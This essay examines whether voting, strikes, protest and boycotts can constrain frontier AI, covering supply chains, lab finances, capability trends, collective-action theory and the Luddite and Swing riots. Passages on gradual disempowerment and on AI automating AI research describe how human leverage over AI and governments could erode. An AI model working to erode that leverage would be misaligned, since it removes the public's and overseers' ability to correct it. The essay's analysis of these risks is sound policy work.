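# Can voting, strikes and protest constrain advanced AI? The record of collective action against powerful technologies

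## What it means to constrain a technology, and how citizens and workers can do it

Collective action is people acting together for a shared aim. For more than two hundred years, citizens and workers have directed it at new technologies by voting, striking, marching, signing petitions, boycotting products and refusing to do the work. Some wanted the technology gone. Many others would have accepted it later, somewhere else, or on better terms. Since 2023, campaigners, unions and voters have used the same methods on artificial intelligence, including frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. How far they can constrain it depends a good deal on what its developers need from other people.

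### What frontier AI is, and what its makers need

Developers train an AI model rather than write it line by line. They have computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, in a large mathematical function until the function predicts its training data well. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can then run the model to answer questions, write software or carry out longer tasks. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) lead the field. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 of the organisations that build general-purpose models, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and traced their suppliers, investors, partners and customers to about 9,700 organisations. Only a handful of the 36 compete to build the most advanced models.

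Very few companies can make the specialised chips that provide compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of each layer of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because one company makes them all. Advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, scores 8,100. Cloud computing scores 1,410, and the use of frontier models, which draws most of the public debate, is the least concentrated layer at about 1,150.

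The chips sit in data centres, buildings full of computers, and the largest for AI draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity or more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that one serving Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity in mid-2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and capital costs of $35 billion. Such a building needs land, cooling water, a grid connection and permits.

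Skilled AI staff are few, and even fewer people can push the frontier forward. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and $35 billion of revenue over the preceding twelve months, or about $6.6 million per employee, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi's close reading of the company's share-sale prospectus.

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, against third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on the same prospectus. Customers mostly pay for what they use, while many infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave the company short of cash. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* also reports this risk from the filing. But Anthropic held about $130 billion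 in cash and short-term investments in June.

Finally, developers need legal permission to build, connect to the grid, use other people's data and sell the product. These requirements create veto points, which are stages in a decision, such as a permit, a court case or a vote, where opponents can block a project. Veto points favour opponents in one respect, because a developer needs every approval and a single refusal can stop the project.

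Each of these needs is a place to apply pressure, but the pressure varies a great deal in strength. A group has leverage when it can withhold something its opponent cannot easily do without, or impose something its opponent cannot easily bear. In Akimitsu's version, which concerns suppliers, whoever controls an input that nobody else can supply controls the output that requires it. By that measure, a few chip and equipment makers and the governments that license their exports have the most leverage over frontier AI. Ordinary citizens can use that leverage only through those governments, which are often foreign. A town's voters can refuse a data centre directly, but the company can look for another town or another country. According to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*, Anthropic told investors that opposition to data centres had become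 more organised and that it was expanding its network abroad to depend less on the United States. So citizens can mostly act directly only on the inputs that are easier to replace. Staff may be the exception, since they are both scarce and able to act for themselves.

### Stopping, delaying, redirecting and setting terms

People who argue about whether a protest "worked" often have different outcomes in mind. One is stopping a technology, which means that nobody goes on to build or use it, at least within some territory. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, lists a surprising number of abandoned projects, among them nuclear-powered aircraft, which governments dropped over their risks and costs.

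Delaying a technology postpones it without ruling it out. In England, inventors and investors left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries, Maas writes, because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed the mills. This was an unusual case of a de facto moratorium, a halt in practice without a law that forbids the activity. A delay is worthwhile if somebody uses the time, for instance to write safety rules or retrain workers. It can also end development if investors lose patience.

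Redirecting a technology means changing what gets built, or in what order. Maas describes a strategy called differential technological development, which speeds up protective technologies and slows down hazardous ones. For AI, this might mean doing more to make systems controllable before making them more capable.

Setting terms lets the technology go ahead under conditions. In 1977, after months of public hearings, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, allowed gene-splicing research to proceed under local safety rules that went beyond the federal ones. The city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, according to the historical essay in Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*. Whether a campaigner would count that outcome as a success might depend on whether they had wanted a ban or inspections.

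The four outcomes can require much the same tools. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute analysis of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, that a state that wants high confidence of slowing or steering development must be able to monitor large training runs, just as it would to halt them. Barnett allows that a government content with less certainty could use lighter tools, such as making companies legally liable for harm.

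### Research, building and deployment

It also matters which stage of AI development a campaign targets. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments and to models it never released. A rule that covered only final training runs would not cover most of this research. And once a company has learned which methods work, a rival that finds out can copy the result for much less money.

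Building, the most visible stage, means constructing the data centres and training the large models. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, most of which sit in relatively few large data centres. Neighbours, utilities and planning boards notice these data centres.

Deployment is the use of the finished model, by anyone from a film studio to an army. The physical bottleneck largely disappears at this stage, because a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train. Models are also easy to copy, since the weights of the largest openly available ones take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once a developer has released the weights, no vote or strike can recall them. Collective action can still constrain particular uses, because each employer, school or ministry decides whether to adopt the model, and the people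 affected know whom to confront.

A victory at one stage may leave the others unaffected. In 2020 British students forced their government to withdraw an algorithm that had assigned their A-level grades, but this did not stop research on algorithms. By contrast, Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, ask whether democracies should permit any pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people can. That question concerns research and building, long before any employer or ministry decides how to use the result.

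### The routes

Elections influence officeholders, and much of that influence comes before polling day, because a politician who expects to lose votes over an issue may change position. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, the committee that runs Republican campaigns for the US Senate warned in a private memo in August 2026 that Senator Jon Husted of Ohio could lose his seat over data centres, and that his defeat would make other politicians keep away from them. In a referendum or local ballot measure, voters decide the question themselves, and if the result is binding, a company has to comply within that jurisdiction.

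Citizens can campaign for a law between elections by lobbying legislators, presenting evidence, seeking publicity and having people who suffered harm testify. A law binds every company in the territory, including those that no protest would embarrass, though enforcement is a weakness. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI systems, describes both a successful campaign and a failure of enforcement. Survivors of deepfake harassment (faked images of real people) and their allies campaigned until the United States passed the Take It Down Act. Several European data protection authorities fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which has largely avoided paying because it has no office or assets there.

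Each day of a strike costs the employer income and the workers their wages, so the outcome depends partly on who can hold out longer. What the strikers win goes into a contract that binds the employers who sign it. The screenwriters who struck for 148 days in 2023, one of the cases in HIIG's *AI resistance* (2025), wanted limits on how Hollywood studios used AI to write scripts. They were bargaining over the use of AI in one industry, and the companies that build the models did not take part in the negotiations.

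Protest usually works indirectly. Marches, vigils and petitions influence third parties whose opinion the target cares about, such as the press, voters, regulators and customers. Civil disobedience, the open and deliberate breaking of a law, adds physical obstruction and the publicity of arrests. Pi and colleagues found that disputes ended quickly when the harm was clear, it was obvious who had caused it, and an easy alternative was available. The A-level case met all three conditions, and the government gave way within the year. Numbers and publicity were not enough when the harm lay in the future and the demand concerned the core of the institution's business.

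A boycott puts pressure on a company in proportion to the share of revenue it takes away. Boycotting Anthropic would therefore depend mostly on large corporate buyers, since five customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A thousand individual subscribers would have little effect unless they also embarrassed one of those five. Investors can also withhold money, but they have little say within the company because the founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

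People who build a technology can put pressure on their own employer by declining a project, objecting to a particular customer, leaking information or resigning together. A company that cannot replace them quickly has reason to listen. Staff protests helped end Google's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Later protests against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, failed, and Pi and colleagues point to a contract that barred Google from withdrawing the service. Barnett adds that if AI systems come to do AI research themselves, restrictions on human researchers will become much less effective. Refusal by those researchers presumably would too.

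### Counterfactual influence

A campaign's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose a campaign presses a parliament to pass a law on AI, and the law passes. That result alone reveals little about the campaign's influence. If, to use invented numbers, the law had a 35% chance of passing with the campaign and a 20% chance without it, the campaign added 15 percentage points. *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017), a paper on attributing climate events to their causes, uses the term "factual probability" for a figure like the 35% and "counterfactual probability" for one like the 20%, which is the chance in a hypothetical world without the supposed cause.

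If 100 parliaments were in this position, each facing such a campaign, about 35 would pass the law. Provided the campaign never turns anyone against the law, 20 of those would have passed it anyway and 15 would pass it because of the campaign. The other 65 would reject it. Someone who sees a single parliament pass the law cannot tell whether the campaign made the difference, and campaigners who claim the credit are right in 15 cases out of 35, or about 43%. When the law fails, critics call the campaign useless, although it had raised the chance of passing from 20% to 35%.

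On the same assumption, a campaign is more likely than not to be the reason for a given success only if it at least doubled the chance of success, here from 20% to 40%. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) derives this threshold and cites a US court that applied it in litigation over silicone breast implants. The assumption matters because campaigns can provoke a backlash. If the campaign lost the law in five parliaments that would otherwise have passed it, the same total of 35 means it won 20 that would otherwise have refused. The campaign is then the reason for 20 of the 35 successes, about 57%, although the net gain is still 15 points.

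In real cases, nobody knows the figure that the invented example put at 20%. Researchers who publish estimates of protest influence have to infer it, typically by looking at similar places that saw less protest. This comparison can mislead, because organisers tend to go where they think they can win, and success there may have been more likely from the start. The historical record is also biased. Maas points out that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, while technologies that nobody built get little mention, if anyone recorded them at all. Even where records survive, the reasons are hard to separate. Governments have dropped projects because of cost, bureaucratic infighting and diplomatic haggling, and Maas finds that in a few cases they did so because of real concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure.

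## The argument that politics and protest are too slow and too weak

Many people who follow frontier AI expect voters, strikers and protesters to make almost no difference to it, whatever they try. They have at least five separate reasons: speed, rivalry, money, a falling need for human work, and secrecy. Someone can accept one and reject the rest, and answering the worry about speed does not answer the worry about money.

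### Capability doubles in months

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks their progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. If the trend held, time horizons would double about 6.7 times in the two years between US congressional elections, growing roughly 100-fold. People who elected a Congress when models could handle a 27-hour task would next vote when models could handle a task of about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

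A campaign that starts from nothing has to find members and persuade legislators, then wait while an agency writes rules and courts hear challenges. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research during 2027 at not far under half, and argues that a plan that needs more time than that is a bad plan, as is one that fails if events take longer. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, who saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. It adds that most people who worry about such risks still expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

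In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long humans need for each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Changing the 3.6-month doubling time by 10% in either direction gives growth of between about 67-fold and 170-fold over two years, compared with the original hundredfold, so the conclusion hardly changes.

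It is much less clear how large a gain in capability a hundredfold increase in task length represents. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that existing measures can show which of two models is better but not by how much. If time horizon measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been bigger than all previous AI progress, which few people would accept.

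Work inside the companies is also messier than METR's tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used an 80% success threshold instead of 50% and found that agents managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart implied a figure 33 times higher for OpenAI. If the length of task agents can manage doubles every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap closes in about 18 months, but Naam argues that the gap has been widening because real-world horizons grow more slowly than the benchmark. METR's staff also asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, although the newest models came close, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon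 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So campaigners may have longer than the arithmetic implies, perhaps by a year or two.

Even on the fastest estimate of AI progress, a rule need not go out of date each time capability doubles. A law that makes a company liable for the damage its models do, or requires it to admit inspectors, applies in the same way to a model that can complete one-hour tasks and one that can complete thousand-hour tasks. A cap on training compute goes out of date sooner, because developers learn to get more out of the same chips, but legislators can let an agency lower the cap without a new law.

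In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Veitch (2025) thinks law will fail because an autonomous AI is not a legal person and the threat of punishment does not deter it. Applying legal norms to it is therefore a category mistake, in democracies and dictatorships alike. This objection has little to do with delay. But courts have long handled harm from things they cannot punish, such as dangerous animals and defective products, by holding the owner or maker responsible. That approach works for frontier AI while an identifiable company trains and runs the model, but much less well once anyone can download the weights.

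Governments can also move quickly. Germany shut its oldest reactors within a week of the Fukushima accident in 2011. Governments tend to act this fast after a visible accident or discovery makes a technology's danger plain to the public, and it helps if officials already have the legal power to act. Someone who shares Christiano's fears would answer that AI's first unmistakable warning might be the disaster itself.

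### Whoever stops loses to whoever does not

The best-known popular version of the argument from rivalry is in *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman describes "containment" as an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms for controlling technology. He thinks containment looks impossible given the incentives that drive technology forward, yet insists that it "must be possible". The book's reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly objected that Suleyman undermines this appeal by recounting how containment has largely failed in the past, as when the Ottoman Empire tried to restrict printing.

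In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism to explain why resistance to technology fails so regularly, which he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies adopt or refuse technologies for many reasons, but a society that refuses one that would make it richer or stronger risks being conquered or losing ground until it copies its competitors. Over time, competition eliminates the refusals. Dafoe limits the claim by scale. A historian may find a great deal of free choice in one town over ten years, but will find much less in the whole world over a century.

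The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease. The conjecture sets no date, so it is consistent with a delay of fifty years. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom also observes that human social organisation has grown in scale, which creates new opportunities for coordination.

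A campaigner who wants ten years to make AI controllable therefore need not disagree with Bostrom. Dafoe's argument is harder to answer, because ten years is long enough for a rival to take the lead. How much force it has depends largely on what the rivals want. If each of two countries would keep building whatever the other did, because the advantage seems worth more than the danger, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone do not solve it. If each would rather stop, and keeps building only for fear of stopping alone, they are in a stag hunt. A conditional pause can then work, with each side promising to stop building more capable models if all its main rivals credibly do the same. Both sides would need to check compliance, for example by monitoring large training runs, as Barnett describes.

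Public pressure might matter in both situations. Voters who fear the technology can make it politically harder for their government to continue, which may turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But this works only in countries where voters have some power. If one country's public pushes its government to stop and the other government faces no such pressure, the first country halts alone and, under Dafoe's mechanism, loses out.

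### A few companies against a scattered public

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often fail to act on an interest their members share. Everyone enjoys the result whether or not they helped to get it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. In a small group, one member's share of the gain may be large enough to justify the effort even if nobody else joins in.

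Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety rule is worth $40 to each of 250 million adults, or $10 billion in total, and costs five AI companies $1 billion each. The public gains twice what the companies lose, but each company has far more reason to act than any one adult. A company that can cut the rule's chances by ten percentage points saves $100 million on average, and would pay lobbyists up to that much. An adult whose letter to a legislator raises the chances by one in a million gains a small fraction of a cent on average, less than the price of a stamp. AI companies and investors have behaved much as Olson would expect, for instance by funding super PACs, US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections.

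Olson explained why some large groups do organise by pointing to selective incentives, which are benefits only for those who join or penalties only for those who refuse. A union that offers its members insurance, or controls who may work in a trade, can build up a strike fund when a loose public of newspaper readers cannot. Critics object that this doesn't explain why millions of people vote and march although one more person makes almost no difference. They seem to do it out of anger, or duty, or because their friends are going. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that laws with scattered beneficiaries and concentrated opponents do pass when some energetic person turns a scandal into a cause, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s.

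People also have more reason to act when the stakes are higher. If a rule would spare each adult a 10% risk of death, and each values their own life at $10 million, the rule is worth $1 million to each of them. A letter with a one-in-a-million chance of securing the rule is then worth $1 to its sender, roughly the price of a stamp. Olson's argument is strongest against campaigns over mild harms, and it weakens if people come to believe the graver warnings about AI. It hardly applies where the harm falls on a small group, such as the neighbours of a proposed data centre.

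The companies don't always want the same thing either. OpenAI says governments should require AI developers to track and publicly report signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. This is only modest evidence that the companies disagree, since OpenAI already publishes such figures and a reporting rule would burden it less than it would burden a more secretive rival.

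### When states and firms stop needing people

A strong enough movement might overcome speed, rivalry and money, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect that movements themselves will grow weaker. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, and that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems doing so explicitly, by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit influence matters more, and it is hard to notice because nobody has seen a society without it.

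They then argue that AI may remove this dependence on people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI might compete with people across nearly all mental work, leaving them fewer places to move to. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that uses faster, cheaper AI, and a government that relies on human soldiers and officials fears falling behind one that does not.

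Strikers lose leverage when their employer can replace them with AI, and an industry that many people refuse to work for can use AI to fill the jobs. Boycotters lose leverage as their share of spending shrinks. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so workers and consumers still have a great deal of leverage.

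Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled taxpayers and willing soldiers. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, and a government that abuses the people they come from risks a coup. Automated forces would weaken that check, and AI surveillance might let a government break up protests before they began. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret might become too complicated for citizens to use. People would still vote, but politicians would have less reason to fear the result.

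Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national output: (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)). Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, 1 − α is labour's share, and ε is an elasticity that affects the size of the taxable labour base. With ε set at 0.5 for illustration and labour's share at 60%, the ceiling is about 46% of output. If labour's share fell to 20%, the ceiling would be about 18%, and at 5% it would be just under 5%. The government would then need revenue from something other than its citizens' wages, most likely the profits of AI.

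Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives mainly on outside income such as oil revenue. Because it does not need to tax its citizens, they take less part in politics, and it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison but wrongly say that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Gulf governments have typically given citizens public jobs, free health care and low taxes, and expected political quiet in return. If the analogy holds, it suggests that people would live comfortably but have little political say, at least at first.

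Political scientists have disputed for years whether oil weakens democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods instead of comparing oil states with others at one moment, and found no general tendency for growing oil income to make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross, in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), re-examined that analysis and found a harmful effect, but only from about the 1970s, when governments of oil-producing countries took control of revenues that foreign companies had kept. Norway was already a firm democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one.

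So oil money seems better at keeping autocrats in power than at bringing down old democracies, and its effect depends heavily on who collects the income. The income from AI currently goes to private companies, and a state that takes only a modest tax from them is not yet a rentier. In another respect, though, the comparison with oil states makes the danger look smaller than it is, because those states still need human police, soldiers and civil servants, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that might not.

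Pensioners may be a better counterexample than Norway. They seldom strike or serve in armies, and many pay little tax, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on everybody else, including the officials who count the votes. They also doubt that taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds would solve the problem, because citizens would come to depend on the state, which would gain leverage over them. Irwin and colleagues nevertheless want governments to pass a surcharge on the use of AI models soon, before those governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Both groups describe leverage that people still have but may lose, which is a reason to use it early.

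### The strongest models stay inside

The public learns about frontier models late, and from the companies that build them. METR staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, with access to results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's earlier figure was 1.7 times, and METR's was higher because it counted unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed apart from a single jump.

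METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. That reason may well be sincere, which makes the problem harder, because the facts voters would need to judge the danger could also help a rival increase it. Mother Jones reports that companies still decide what access evaluators get, while rules on independent audits slowly take shape.

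But AI companies' secrecy is incomplete. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had censored its report, and the published conclusions were enough to start a public argument. OpenAI has released monthly success rates for its agents, and Naam wants other companies to compete with it on openness. Legislators can also require companies to disclose information to an inspector who keeps the sensitive parts confidential, as bank regulators do.

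Lazar and Pascal argue that the public should have a say before an AI system is finished, not just react to it afterward. Writing in early 2024, they held that artificial general intelligence would reshape everyone's life and that it was self-evidently undemocratic for a few people at a few companies to decide to build it. They consider rules for building it safely necessary but not sufficient, because citizens must first decide whether they want it at all. Asking the public for suggestions is not enough, because the company still chooses the questions. If the public did say yes, Lazar and Pascal would want deep democratic oversight and a strong publicly funded developer alongside the private ones.

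Even a system that reliably did as it was told would not satisfy them. If it governed better than people, they expect that people would hand it one decision after another until little self-government remained. They cite human cloning as evidence that a society can refuse a technology. The example shows that restraint is possible, but cloning gives armies and industries little advantage, so it is weak evidence against Dafoe. Their case for consent does not depend on this example, because people can have a right to decide something even when they are likely to lose.

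### What the history should look like if the sceptics are right

If campaigners lose because technology moves too fast, they should do better against technologies that take a decade to build, such as nuclear power stations, than against machines that an industry can install in a few years. We would also expect their wins against fast-moving technologies to come shortly after a warning event, and laws often to arrive after the technology they regulate is in general use.

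If rivalry undermines refusals, they should last only where the technology gives no great military or commercial advantage, or where rivals give it up together. A country that alone refuses something valuable should change its mind within a few decades or suffer visibly for it. A country that gave up a powerful weapon without suffering for it would be strong evidence against the argument.

If Olson is right, the size of a march should matter less than who is marching. Small groups with a lot to lose should beat majorities with a mild preference, except after a scandal or where an organisation already collects dues and enforces discipline.

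Because of secrecy, people are likely to protest against things they can see, such as reactors and building sites, and to protest late or not at all against work in closed laboratories, unless an insider talks or the work leaves traces that outsiders can detect.

Labour history can test only part of the argument from erosion. If the argument is right, workers who strike while their employer still needs them should get better terms than workers who wait until the machines run without them, and there are plenty of past cases of both. But every government in that history still needed human taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so past successes cannot show that citizens would keep their influence over a government that did not need them.

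## The Luddites and the Swing riots

Between 1811 and 1831, English textile workers and then farm labourers broke many hundreds of machines. Most of them could not vote, and the government sent soldiers against them and hanged some of them. Both movements had mixed results, although people who think resistance to technology is hopeless often cite the Luddites.

### Textile workers, 1811 to 1816

The Luddite protests began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-worked frames that many of them rented from merchants called hosiers. The frame had been invented about two centuries earlier. The knitters objected to low piece rates, the hiring of untrained workers, payment in goods instead of cash, and wide frames that produced cheap, inferior stockings. According to the historian Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they first removed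 the wires the frames needed to work, early in 1811, and left them in local churches as hostages. When the employers did not give in, the knitters broke about 60 frames in one night. That November, attackers at the village of Bulwell destroyed a hosier's wide frames but left the standard ones alone, even though gunfire had killed one of their men.

In Yorkshire, workers objected to the machines themselves. Croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked the shearing frames that were replacing their skilled work. In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds broke power looms, often during riots over food prices.

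Letters to employers carried the name of a fictional leader, General Ludd. Griffin traces the name to a Ned Lud who had destroyed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779. "Luddite" later became a term of scorn for anyone who dislikes new technology without thinking about it, but that description fits these workers badly. Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952) points out that Lancashire rioters of 1778 to 1780 had already spared small spinning machines and destroyed the larger ones that suited only factories.

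Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered villages and had no strike fund, so they struggled to sustain a strike. Smashing frames kept strike-breakers from using them and imposed the loss on the hosiers who owned them. Workers had few legal alternatives. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 forbade them to band together for higher wages, and at most 3% of the English population could vote. In 1809 Parliament repealed an old rule that reserved woollen work for people who had served an apprenticeship. Weavers petitioned against the change, and one petition reportedly had more than 130,000 signatures, but Parliament did little for them.

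The Frame-Breaking Act of 1812 raised the maximum penalty for the offence from fourteen years' exile in a penal colony to death. Hobsbawm puts the number of troops sent against the Luddites at 12,000, and EBSCO at about 13,000. Both figures exceed the size of the army Wellington took to Portugal in 1808. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* claims that Britain was using more soldiers against the Luddites than against Napoleon in Europe at the time, which is wrong, because Wellington's army had grown much larger by 1812.

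Victorian Web records seven sentences of transportation at Nottingham in March 1812. Courts at Lancaster and Chester hanged about ten people that year, some of them for food riots. In January 1813 a special court at York hanged three men for murdering a mill owner, and Executed Today's *1813* describes the hanging of 14 more about a week later. These hangings add up to about 27, so Macmillan's total of 60 to 70 looks far too high.

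The main wave had ended by December 1812, partly because of the repression and partly because trade had improved. Isolated attacks continued until 1816, when a gang broke more than fifty lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat moved the business to Devon.

### Farm labourers, 1830 to 1831

Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided farm labourers with up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold. On 24 August 1830, labourers in the Elham Valley in Kent broke one of these machines after warning farmers to stop using them. The magistrates could have transported the machine-breakers for seven years but feared reprisals and gave them four days in gaol. Labourers elsewhere took the sentence as a vindication, according to Griffin, and the riots spread across southern and eastern England.

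Threatening letters carried the name of "Captain Swing", a fictional figure like General Ludd. The rioters wanted higher wages, better poor relief and an end to the machines, and some farmers joined them in the hope of paying lower tithes to the Church. Between August and December 1830, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. The courts heard 1,976 cases, sent 644 people to prison, transported 505 and had 19 executed. Parliament had by then legalised unions in a narrow form, but farm labourers had none. Some at Tolpuddle in Dorset later formed one, and in 1834 a court transported six of them for swearing a secret oath.

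Poor harvests and the enclosure of common land, which took away labourers' grazing, also contributed to the unrest. To gauge how much the machines mattered, Caprettini and Voth's *Rage against the Machines* (2020) compared 9,674 parishes. Nobody counted threshing machines at the time, so Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning one and added the machines listed in official farming surveys. Parishes with a recorded machine had a 26.1% chance of a riot, against 13.6% for the rest.

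That gap could overstate or understate the machines' effect. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, and parishes with machines may have differed in other ways. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to estimate the effect. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter soils, so parishes with more heavy clay had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. Clay parishes had been no calmer than others before 1830, but they had fewer riots afterwards. By this method, each extra recorded machine led to more than six additional riots, whereas the simple comparison gives fewer than 0.4.

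The larger figure, 6.4 riots per machine, cannot be literally true. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.31 riots, so at that rate the recorded machines would account for about 0.39 riots per parish, more than took place. Most machines probably never appeared in the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had advertised one, so each recorded machine probably represents several. The evidence that machines caused unrest is fairly strong, but nobody knows how much of the unrest they caused.

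The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong near manufacturing towns as elsewhere, presumably because displaced labourers could find other work there. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. These comparisons don't use the soil method, so they are more tentative, but they agree with Griffin's observation that many farmers had used threshing machines for years before anyone attacked them, which suggests that labourers tolerated the machines until they had no other way to make a living.

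### Riots and the vote for reform

In March 1831 the House of Commons approved, by 302 votes to 301, a bill to extend the vote to more property owners. The Whig government, which had proposed the bill, then called an election that became in effect a referendum on it. Most of the Swing riots took place between the 1830 election and this one, so researchers can study whether the riots changed how people voted.

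Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the Swing riots within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared the share of seats that Whigs and their Radical allies won in 1831 with earlier results, allowing for local differences such as employment and the power of landowners over elections. Each additional riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share. Overall, that share rose from 42.9% to 56.6%. Aidt and Franck say the riots explain about half of the increase, but by their figures the riots raised the share to 48.1%, which accounts for about two-fifths of it.

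Aidt and Franck's other methods gave larger effects. For one, they used walking time from Sevenoaks, where they place the first riots, reasoning that riots spread along the roads regardless of local politics. Its estimate is large enough to account for the whole increase. Local riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which was held before most of them happened, and riots 50 to 75 km away had no clear effect in 1831. Both findings suggest that voters were reacting to violence they had seen for themselves. Aidt and Franck think these voters, who knew of the July 1830 revolution in France, backed a limited reform to head off a larger upheaval.

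Whig leaders had wanted reform before the riots began, and the bill still had to get past the House of Lords and the king. Aidt and Franck expect that Parliament would have passed a reform eventually, so the riots probably affected when it passed. The Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2–3% of the population to 4–6%. It did not give farm labourers the vote, and most of them had to wait until 1884. The riots' largest political effect seems to have been on a measure that few rioters had asked for and that gave them nothing directly.

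### What machine breaking delayed

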